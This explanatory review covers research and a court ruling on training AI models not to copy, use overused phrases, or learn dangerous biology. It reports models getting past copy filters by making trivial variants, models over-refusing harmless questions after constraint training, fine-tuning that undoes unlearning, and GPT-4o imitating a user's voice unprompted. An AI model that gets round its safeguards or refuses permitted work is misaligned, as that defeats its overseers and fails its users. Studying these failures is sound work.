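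MemFree made outputs much less similar to the training data on average, but some were still near-copies. When it blocked an exact continuation, models misspelled a word, changed the spacing or replaced "and" with "&", then continued the memorised text. They did this without being prompted to evade the block. When the most probable token is unavailable, the next most probable is often a trivial variant, and the altered text is still close enough to the original for the model to continue the passage.

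GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had a filter to block suggestions that matched public code. It stopped Copilot from reproducing a well-known function from a video game, but when Ippolito and colleagues translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote the function with French names. A person would recognise either version as a copy. The model had learned the function well enough to restyle it, so a filter that compared only the wording was unlikely to catch it.

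### What copying measures miss

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested whether a model could stop copying news articles but keep the facts in them, which copyright doesn't protect. Their benchmark, CoTaEval, uses eight measures of similarity. The table gives each method's win rate, or how often its output was less similar to the articles than that of another method chosen at random. It also shows scores for answering questions about the protected articles and about other articles that nobody had asked to remove. MT-Bench rates general conversation out of ten.

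| Method | Win rate against copying | Facts, protected articles | Facts, other articles | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 4.7 |
| Instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 4.4 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 3.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 1.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 2.4 |

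The unlearning methods damaged the model's recall of facts from the other articles as much as its recall of facts from the protected ones. The model had therefore become worse at answering questions about news more than it had forgotten particular articles. A win rate only ranks the methods against each other, so it doesn't show how much copying remained. The retain set helped on TOFU but didn't prevent severe damage here. Wei and colleagues also found that most unlearning methods were very sensitive to their settings.

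Another method, R-CAD, searches for a relevant protected article and lowers the probability of tokens that the article would make more likely. It appeared to preserve every fact only because the questions did not trigger it. When Wei and colleagues made it retrieve the right article, the score for facts fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

CoTaEval covers copying, facts and general ability, but not what happens to passages outside the forget set. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ParaPO*. They used gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn a collection of books, then tested for copying from those books, from web pages and in creative writing. They compared both methods with their own, ParaPO, which uses 16,000 web passages that the model has memorised. Another model paraphrases each passage, and training makes the paraphrase more likely relative to the original.

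| Llama 3.1 8B | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | Overlap in creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Gradient ascent on the books | 28.2% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| NPO on the books | 28.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

Unlearning the books barely affected copying in creative writing, so a developer can't stop a model from copying in general by making it unlearn a few protected works. ParaPO reduced copying everywhere, including from books not used in its training. It also nearly eliminated the model's ability to quote famous public-domain books and poems on request, because quoting and copying rely on the same memory. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning fell by about three to five points.

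Chen and colleagues then trained a version that can be instructed to allow or avoid copying. In the chat model Tulu 3, allowing copying kept quotation almost unchanged, at 27.5% compared with 28.0% before. Disallowing it reduced copying of web text from 19.9% to 7.6%. The memorised text therefore remains in the weights, and anyone who controls the instruction can retrieve it.

ParaPO trains models to paraphrase instead of copying, which may be enough when the concern is a writer's exact words. But plot and characters can matter as much as wording, even in copyright. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) trained small models on a collection of fiction and scored their outputs on style, narrative voice, characters and plot, among other features. The scores were close to the maximum, and NPO reduced the collection's influence but did not remove it.

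### Overused phrases

Developers can use the same kind of training to make a model's writing less repetitive. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, counted phrases that language models use far more often than people do. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing.

When a listed phrase appears in full, Paech and colleagues' sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and continues from there. Forbidding the first token of every phrase from the start would also block unrelated words, such as "cats" if "catatonic" begins with the token "cat". The sampler removed every listed phrase with no loss of writing quality, but slowed generation by 69–96%.

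Final token preference optimisation (FTPO) avoids that delay by training the model on the sampler's corrections. Each training example is an unfinished text, such as "Once upon a time, Princess", with "Elara" as the rejected next token and several other names as acceptable ones. FTPO raises the scores of the acceptable tokens only until they lead the rejected one by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens.

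They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model to prefer one text over another. DPO raises the probability of only one alternative per example and has no such cut-off.

| Gemma 3 12B | Listed phrases | Reduction in their use | Writing quality (of 100) | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
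| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

DPO did more damage and removed fewer phrases. In a separate test, FTPO without its cut-off removed 98% of the phrases, but writing quality fell sharply to 19.6. As with gradient ascent, much of the harm came from continuing the training after the model had changed its behaviour. Constraining DPO more strongly to stay close to the original model also limited the damage, but removed fewer phrases.

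These scores may not show whether a model has replaced one overused phrase with another. The reduction counts only listed phrases, so a model that named every princess Nadia instead of Elara would score perfectly. Its lexical diversity, a measure of how varied its vocabulary is, might barely change. An AI model judged the writing quality, and Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the test with human readers. FTPO was less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed only 66% of the phrases.

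### Dialects and harmless requests

Average results can hide larger losses for particular groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues found that methods for making models less likely to write toxic text reduced output quality most when the prompt was in African American English or mentioned a minority group. Harmless text of these kinds was often labelled toxic in the training data, so the models learned to avoid the dialect as well as the abuse.

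Paech and colleagues warn that their method could suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles, and recommend checking each list of phrases before using it. To build the lists, they divide a phrase's frequency in the model's writing by its frequency in a collection of human writing, mostly Reddit stories and older books. If a dialect is rare in that collection, its expressions could look overused even if the model used them no more than the dialect's speakers do.

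A constraint can also make a model over-refuse, turning down harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" about the authors they were meant to forget also began saying it to common-sense questions. In CoTaEval, an instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text lowered the score on factual questions about unprotected articles from 40.6 to 33.0. The instruction also made the model refuse more often, which may explain part of the drop. It caused no such drop when the program supplied the article with the question.

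The version of Tulu 3 with a copying switch had a larger loss. Without general examples in its training data, the "not allowed" setting cut copying from the web to 0.1%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to everyday requests, fell from 32.8 to 5.2. When Chen and colleagues added general examples, the score was 23.9. It isn't clear how much of the loss came from refusals and how much from worse answers. Counting refusals of harmless requests before and after training would separate the two.

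### Whether less memorisation brings more variety

Reducing memorisation might widen a model's range, because a model that recalls one fixed continuation has less room for others. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, trained families of models that differ only in a setting, α, meant to control the pressure to memorise. Their training objective is

(1 − α) · ordinary loss + α · sharpened loss

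The sharpened loss divides the model's token scores by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities, which exaggerates the differences between them. At α = 0, training is ordinary. Zhang and Emami sampled ten continuations of each of eight prompts and measured self-similarity, the number of distinct words two continuations share divided by the number that appear in either. The average rose steadily from 0.372 at α = 0 to 0.528 at α = 1, so the outputs became less varied as α increased.

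This is weak evidence that preventing memorisation would add variety, because the experiment only raises the pressure above its ordinary level. Much of the variety at α = 0 was also worthless, such as a claim that the capital of France is also the capital of the United States, and less variety is an improvement when a prompt has one right answer.

There is also some doubt about what α controls. Models with a higher α answered more questions correctly when those questions had been in their training data, as one would expect from memorisation. But Zhang and Emami report that the models' advantage in predicting familiar over unfamiliar text shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They interpret the smaller gap as stronger memorisation, although memorising the familiar text should make the gap larger.

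Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, measure variety without rewarding nonsense. They use small artificial tasks in which a program can check every output. In one task, the model learns a hidden network of parents and children from examples, then has to produce new sets of two siblings followed by their parent. This resembles writing a pun, where the writer has to think of the punchline before the words that lead up to it. The score is

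(number of different outputs that are valid and absent from the training data) / (all outputs)

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 30 are memorised and 20 are invalid. The other 50 include ten repeats, so the score is 0.4. Replacing the memorised outputs with nonsense would leave the score at 0.4, but replacing them with 30 new valid ones would raise it to 0.7.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict one token at a time, with methods that train it to predict several at once. On all four of their tasks, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights memorised less and scored higher with multi-token training. They argue that ordinary training encourages a model to learn local patterns, such as which parent goes with a given child, and to miss the plan behind the whole output.

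Training can therefore reduce copying and increase variety at the same time, at least in artificial tasks. But the improvement came from teaching the model the structure behind its examples, which gave it something to produce other than copies. Gradient ascent and NPO only make the unwanted text less likely, without teaching the model any alternatives.

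## Experiments that leave dangerous text out of training

Gradient ascent and NPO act on a model that has already learned the forbidden material. Data filtering removes the material before training, so there should be nothing to suppress. Most of the experiments concern biology or medicine.

### Missing and suppressed knowledge

A penalty can leave knowledge in the weights, as concept erasure often did in image models. Further training may then restore that knowledge quickly, because it only has to undo the suppression. A model trained without the material has to learn it from the beginning.

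Filtering also has different side effects from unlearning. The model loses whatever else the removed documents would have taught it, such as the ordinary genetics, statistics and English in a paper on a dangerous virus. And filtering doesn't train the model to respond in any particular way when the missing subject comes up, so the model may guess, invent an answer or work one out from what it knows.

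Filters also miss some documents. If a fact appears in 1,000 documents and the filter catches 99% of them, ten remain, which may be enough for a large model to learn the fact. Filtering should therefore work best on precise knowledge that few documents contain.

To measure the effect, researchers have to train two models from scratch that differ only in the removed data. This is expensive, so the models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

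### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92% of the collection.
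2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The program removes those above a threshold.

Because most documents never reach the classifier, it used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One version of the filter used only the word list. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main collection and 9.4% of those in a smaller collection used at the end of training. Another version added the classifier for the smaller collection and removed only 5.0% of its documents, so the classifier approved almost half of those that the word list alone would have removed.

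O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, which gives four choices per question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. To reduce this problem, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text.

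Filtering had no noticeable effect on scores on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, or on the 53 subjects of the MMLU benchmark unrelated to the removed material. These results don't show how filtering affected harmless work close to the removed material, such as vaccine research. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

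Filtering's main advantage was its durability. After 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, the filtered models still resisted relearning it. That is more than ten times as much training as the unlearning methods could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge. These results apply only to the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and the researchers note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

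Filtering offered little protection when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a chatbot write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The filtered models had lost the facts but could still read and reason about biology, an ability that Bogen and colleagues identified as a gap in tests such as WMDP. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both further training and supplied facts.

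O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would make the true version harder to learn. They had a chatbot rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. Although the details were wrong, the documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

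### Filtering parts of documents

Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it, but keeping a document for its harmless parts can leave dangerous passages in the training data. Even short passages can teach a model something, as when GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn enough of it to test, and biology as the related knowledge that the model should keep.

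Rathi and Radford needed examples of medical and non-medical tokens to train a classifier. To label them, they used Gemma 2 9B, an open model whose internal activity other researchers had already separated into thousands of recurring patterns, or features. Another language model described the features and picked out the medical ones, and Rathi and Radford kept 600 of these. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels to process the whole collection.

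Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. Loss masking, like the goldfish loss, leaves them in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a neutral placeholder, so the model never sees the medical words.

In models with 521 million weights, filtering tokens preserved more of the ability to predict biology text than filtering documents did, when the models were equally poor at predicting medical text. Both methods became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

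The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it probably comes from extending the trend beyond the models tested. The computation needed to train a model this way grows roughly with the square of its size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of filtering is large.

On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When Rathi and Radford asked ordinary health questions, the models trained with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Filtering had replaced medical knowledge with false medical advice. That might be preferable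 to working instructions for a weapon, but it is a new problem if patients use the model.

The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Marking tokens as medical more readily can compensate for a poor classifier, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But marking more tokens also made the models somewhat worse at everything. They also warn that the benefit of scale might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

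### Training against the removed text

After filtering, a developer still has the removed documents and could use them as examples of what to avoid. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which the creators of WMDP introduced in 2024, does this once training is complete. It changes the weights to reduce

‖h(forget) − r‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the model's internal activity on a text, h₀ is the original model's activity, r is a fixed random vector, and α sets the balance. The first term makes the activity on forbidden text meaningless, and the second keeps the activity on other text as it was. Rathi and Radford found that RMU made models much worse at predicting medical text, but the effect disappeared almost at once with further medical training. For their largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much of this training as undoing RMU.

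Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, instead use the removed text during the original training. They also used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge:

1. Rank the documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of all tokens.
2. Train the model on the rest in the ordinary way.
3. After every 50 steps, take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

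Gradient ascent ruined models that were already trained in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. It did much less damage in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, perhaps because ordinary training between the ascent steps kept restoring the model's other abilities. They also tried six gentler objectives on a small model, and all gave a worse trade-off than gradient ascent.

The table gives results for models with about a billion weights. The middle three columns show the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model, and a higher loss means worse predictions. The last column shows how much further medical training each model needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, as a multiple of what the document-filtered model needed. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the document-filtered model.

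| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Training needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 1.0 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 2.2 |
| RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 1.5 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 20.4 |

DETER gave the most durable protection, with little damage to general text and biology. For each unit of added loss on medical questions, it added 0.14 on biology questions, compared with 0.24 for RMU and about 0.34 for both kinds of filtering. By that measure, token filtering was hardly more selective than document filtering. Token filtering was also more durable than document filtering, but by much less than in Rathi and Radford's experiment, where undoing token removal took almost nine times as much training as undoing document filtering. The two experiments used different model sizes and removed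 different amounts of text, so it's unclear which result is more typical.

DETER's lead is narrower on medical questions than on medical papers. In a longer run of further training, the DETER model ended up answering the questions at least as well as the token-filtered one. All the methods eventually failed, and even DETER failed after an amount of training that was small in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi changed the strength of both DETER and token filtering for the largest models, so the growth in DETER's advantage with size may not be due to size alone.

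The method can seriously damage a model if it is implemented incorrectly. Training software keeps running averages of recent adjustments to guide the next one. In a small model, letting ordinary training and gradient ascent share these averages raised the loss on biology text by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when they were separate. The loss on general text hardly differed between the two setups, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the damage. Classifier mistakes also do more harm than in ordinary filtering, because the model may train against a harmless document instead of not seeing it.

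### When some bad data helps

Teaching a model to recognise and avoid something bad may be harder if the model has seen too little of it. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), using posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on the same amount of clean web text plus between 0% and 25% 4chan posts. They then applied several methods for making the models less toxic. One of these, steering, finds the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic text and shifts the activity away from them as the model writes.

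The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan posts to models trained on data with 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored automatically from 0 to 100 on continuations of ToxiGen prompts, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
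| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but with every treatment it was less toxic. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, so it is fairer to compare that model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model had both lower toxicity (16.3 against 19.8) and lower loss (2.65 against 2.88). Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and rose when the share was higher.

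Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some must share directions. In a tiny artificial network, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. If a language model has seen little abuse, steering it away from toxicity may therefore also steer it away from unrelated things. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a 4chan-trained model than from that of the clean model.

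The effect may be smaller or different in larger models, and the best share of bad data will probably vary. Because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text fixed, the models given 4chan posts trained on up to 28% more text in total. The extra text might explain some of their general improvement, but probably not why they were so much easier to make less toxic.

O'Brien and colleagues don't think developers should include dangerous biology in training to make a model better at refusing it, because dangerous biology is knowledge, whereas toxicity is a tendency. A model can write an insult with words it learned from harmless text, but it can't give the steps of a laboratory procedure that it never learned and can't work out. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, but that models need bad examples to control tendencies. This hypothesis fits the existing results, but no experiment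 has yet compared the two cases under the same conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Rathi and Radford tested whether models can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from their training. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering over-refused severely, rejecting ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Filtering therefore doesn't always make refusal harder to teach, but the result can depend heavily on the filtering method.

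Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models learned to recognise unfamiliar words, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are abusive. This may also explain why the models could tell medicine from other subjects but were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss vaccines but refuse questions about making a virus more infectious would need it to make that finer kind of distinction.

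### Biological models without certain viruses

Developers also filter the training data of models that work with biological sequences. Evo 2 is an open model that predicts and generates DNA one letter at a time. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from across the tree of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to release the model without making it useful for designing viruses that cause disease in people.

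Brixi and colleagues report that Evo 2 poorly predicted the genomes of the viruses excluded from its training data, and that its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects. When they tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were "effectively random". Its predictions for bacterial and human proteins were competitive with those of leading models. The intended loss is wide, however, because the excluded viruses include those that infect crops and livestock as well as people. Brixi and colleagues also warn that further training for a specific task might undo the protection.

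No version of Evo 2 was trained on unfiltered data, so nobody knows how well it would have handled these viruses if they had been in its training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with a different type of model, which learns to fill in hidden parts of proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins.

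The researchers measured how well each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. Filtering blocked most of the benefit of scale for viral proteins but almost none of it for other proteins. Moving from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the increase was 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

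The losses differed widely between virus families. Most of the loss in the largest model came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had learned best, while predictions for some other families hardly changed. Further training on the removed families restored most of what the models had lost. This took modest resources, although larger models needed more. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a sufficient safeguard and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

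Maiwald and colleagues also tested how much data a developer has to remove. For a model with 650 million weights, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect people took out 0.11% of the collection. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%, about 42 times as much, but increased the model's loss on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much. When they removed only some of the viruses, the damage was mostly limited to the removed families. A narrow filter therefore preserves the model's performance on harmless related families, but it offers little protection against a dangerous virus from a family that nobody thought to exclude.

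## What released products and court rulings show

The effect of a constraint is hard to isolate in a released product, because companies usually change the data, size and training methods all at once. Researchers can instead train two models that differ in only one respect. Released products still show which constraints companies choose, and a German court has ruled on what one of these products had memorised.

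### GEMA v Suno

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued Suno over six well-known songs. On 31 July, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled largely in GEMA's favour. Suno had trained versions 3.5 and 4 of its generator on millions of complete recordings, including these songs, which it had copied from YouTube.

GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's lyrics and title, along with a style such as "Latino Pop". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered the same prompt repeatedly and gave the court the output that showed the copying most clearly.

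| Song | Identical prompts | What the court heard in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Atemlos durch die Nacht | 176 | Same key and tempo, nearly identical chorus melody |
| Big in Japan | 124 | Nearly identical verse melody, simpler synthesiser parts |
| Daddy Cool | 14 | Same question-and-answer structure, simplified bass riff |
| Forever Young | 12 | Verse melody with one small change, beat twice as fast |
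| Rasputin | 8 | Same rhythm, chorus melody like a lower harmony part |
| Mambo No. 5 (chorus only) | 4 | Largely the same melody over a similar two-note bass |

The case doesn't establish how often Suno copied. Each prompt produces two recordings, so GEMA's 338 prompts would have produced 676. GEMA submitted only the six recordings for these songs, though it said that others also infringed. For "Atemlos", at least one of about 352 recordings was a copy, or about 0.3%. Cooper and colleagues count a book passage as extracted if the model's chance of producing it is 0.1%, but they require an exact or nearly exact match, while the court required only a recognisable one.

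The judges listened to the recordings, studied the scores and asked whether an average listener would recognise creative parts of the original. This standard covers variants that automatic measures often miss. In the experiment by Koutsikos and colleagues, a distance threshold missed 85% of AI remakes, so a filter that used such a threshold might have let through some of the songs the judges heard.

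### Why an output filter is not enough

Suno argued that its model's weights held only general musical patterns and didn't have room for even 1% of the training data. It also argued that the lyrics had pushed the model towards the original tunes by fixing the rhythm and stress. The court found the matches too long and complex to be chance and concluded that the model had memorised the songs.

The argument about storage space is weak, because a model can memorise a few famous works without storing most of its training data, as Llama 3.1 70B did with books. The argument about lyrics is stronger, but lyrics constrain the timing of notes much more than their pitch or the chords beneath them. A control could have measured the lyrics' influence by giving the same lyrics to a generator that never trained on the songs and comparing its tunes with the originals.

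Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that, according to the court, a copy doesn't have to be a separate audio file. It is enough that the weights hold the work in a form that technical means can make audible. The court's order therefore prohibits four things separately:

- copying the songs to train a music model
- storing the songs in such a model's weights in Germany
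- offering the model, or an application that uses it, to the public in Germany
- producing altered versions like the six in the case

A perfect output filter would stop the altered versions and might weaken the case against offering the model. But the songs would still be in the weights, and Suno could run the model without the filter. Anti-memorisation guidance has the same limitation because it doesn't change the weights. Unlearning would help only if it removed the songs from the weights rather than just teaching the model to avoid them.

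Suno told the court that it had filters for copyrighted lyrics and restrictions on artists' names. GEMA replied that these were not in place when it sued and did nothing about memorisation. Suno also said that it no longer kept the weights on German servers. The court refused to consider this because Suno had raised it too late, and held that the change could not replace a binding promise backed by penalties.

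A music developer who prevented memorisation during training, with something like the goldfish loss, might be in a stronger legal position than one who relied on a filter. A European copyright exception lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns, unless the owners reserve their rights. The Munich court accepted that this exception covers the preparation of training data but not songs that the model retains. It also wrote that "not all models memorize their training data", according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The developer would still need lawful access to the recordings, which the court found Suno lacked because it had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading.

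The ruling is hard to enforce against a developer with a good filter. The court inferred memorisation from the outputs, so a filter that blocked every recognisable copy could also hide the evidence that the model contained one.

GEMA argued that Suno had made the songs available to people at times of their choosing, as a streaming service does. The court rejected this because a user who may need 176 attempts to get a song can't choose when to hear it. The number of attempts didn't affect the finding about storage.

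The judgment is not final. Suno said it disagreed and was considering an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). Other courts may take a different view. In November 2025, the English High Court decided that Stable Diffusion's weights contain no copies of the pictures used to train it, according to PPC Land. The two findings concern different models, and some models memorise much more than others, so both could be right about the facts.

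The order formally covers only six songs, but Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* argues that in practice Suno would have to stop using GEMA's entire repertoire unless it got a licence. If so, the six songs matter mainly because they represent a much larger group, as the examples in a protected set do.

### Suno v6

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired its older ones the same day. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026) that the company had trained v6 from scratch on different data. The data included recordings that Warner Music had selected and licensed, but none from Universal or Sony, which are suing Suno over its earlier models.

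This is data filtering on a very large scale, but it filters by owner, not by song. v6 could still learn the tune of a Universal song from a cover by an artist on another label. It could also learn a style that Universal recorded if other labels have plenty of similar music. Any loss of range should be greatest in styles where Universal and Sony own most of the recordings.

The earlier models may also have influenced v6 indirectly. Suno makes two versions of every song and records which one the user prefers. Suno says this preference data is the "user data" it used to train v6. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports that v6 draws on preferences learned from the earlier models, which were trained on the disputed recordings. Preferences are much less likely than recordings to teach a model a particular tune, but training on them could still make v6 favour whatever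 users liked in the older models' outputs.

Suno calls v6 its best model yet. When asked how it could improve without Universal's and Sony's recordings, Brody said that much of what makes the models better is "not the data it is trained on", and credited research, model design and tuning. That is plausible, but v6 could have improved overall even if leaving out the recordings hurt it. For example, if better methods raised a quality score by ten points and the missing recordings lowered it by four, v6 would still score six points higher than its predecessor.

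Suno would have to train the same design with and without the recordings to separate the two effects, which would mean using the disputed music again. Outsiders can't do this or collect new outputs from the retired models. They could compare v6's songs with published songs from the older models, but users chose to share the ones they liked, so the comparison would distort the older models' range.

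Suno also offers paying subscribers a model called v6-wild, which it describes as "less predictable and more varied" than the main one. In Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*, Brody says that musicians often want a "brainstorming partner" more than the best output. So Suno seems to see a trade-off between reliable quality and variety. The most likely cause is tuning on users' preferences. If 60% of users prefer a polished pop version of a song to a strange one, a model tuned to match the majority's preference may almost always produce pop.

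For that reason, v6-wild provides little evidence about the missing recordings. A model can also be unpredictable without covering more styles, for example by making more mistakes. Music Business Worldwide, Axios and Engadget all repeat Suno's descriptions of variety and quality, but none reports a measurement of range. A useful test would give v6 and v6-wild the same prompts in many genres, including rare ones, and have listeners judge how many distinct and acceptable songs each produced.

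Suno still blocks direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist or song, but GEMA's prompts did not need an artist's name. Vohra and colleagues found that ACE-Step associated lyrics with their artists even when the prompt did not name them. The Munich ruling doesn't cover the new model, v6, so it leaves open whether v6 has memorised any songs. It is also worth testing for copying of the licensed songs, since Bralios and colleagues found far more copying in models trained on smaller collections.

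### Preset voices in GPT-4o

TruS and teacher-guided unlearning protect people on a list. OpenAI instead limited GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak, to a few approved voices. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the system as of August 2024, and later voice products may work differently.

OpenAI made the preset voices with voice actors and used two safeguards to keep the model to them. In the later stages of training, the example answers the model learned from always used the approved voice for that conversation. A separate classifier also checked the audio as the model generated it and stopped the output if the voice didn't match.

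This protects people OpenAI has never heard of, and nobody has to opt out. It also avoids much of the difficulty with sound-alikes, because the classifier compares each output with one approved voice instead of thousands of protected ones. But the intended loss is much larger, since the model isn't allowed to use any other voice, even for a user who wants to hear their own. The method also can't protect someone who happens to sound like a preset.

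Even after training on approved voices, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice during testing without being asked. It could copy the user's speech from the conversation, much as VoiceBox could imitate people whose recordings had been left out of its training data. OpenAI had taught GPT-4o to avoid other voices but had not removed its ability to produce them, so it still needed the classifier.

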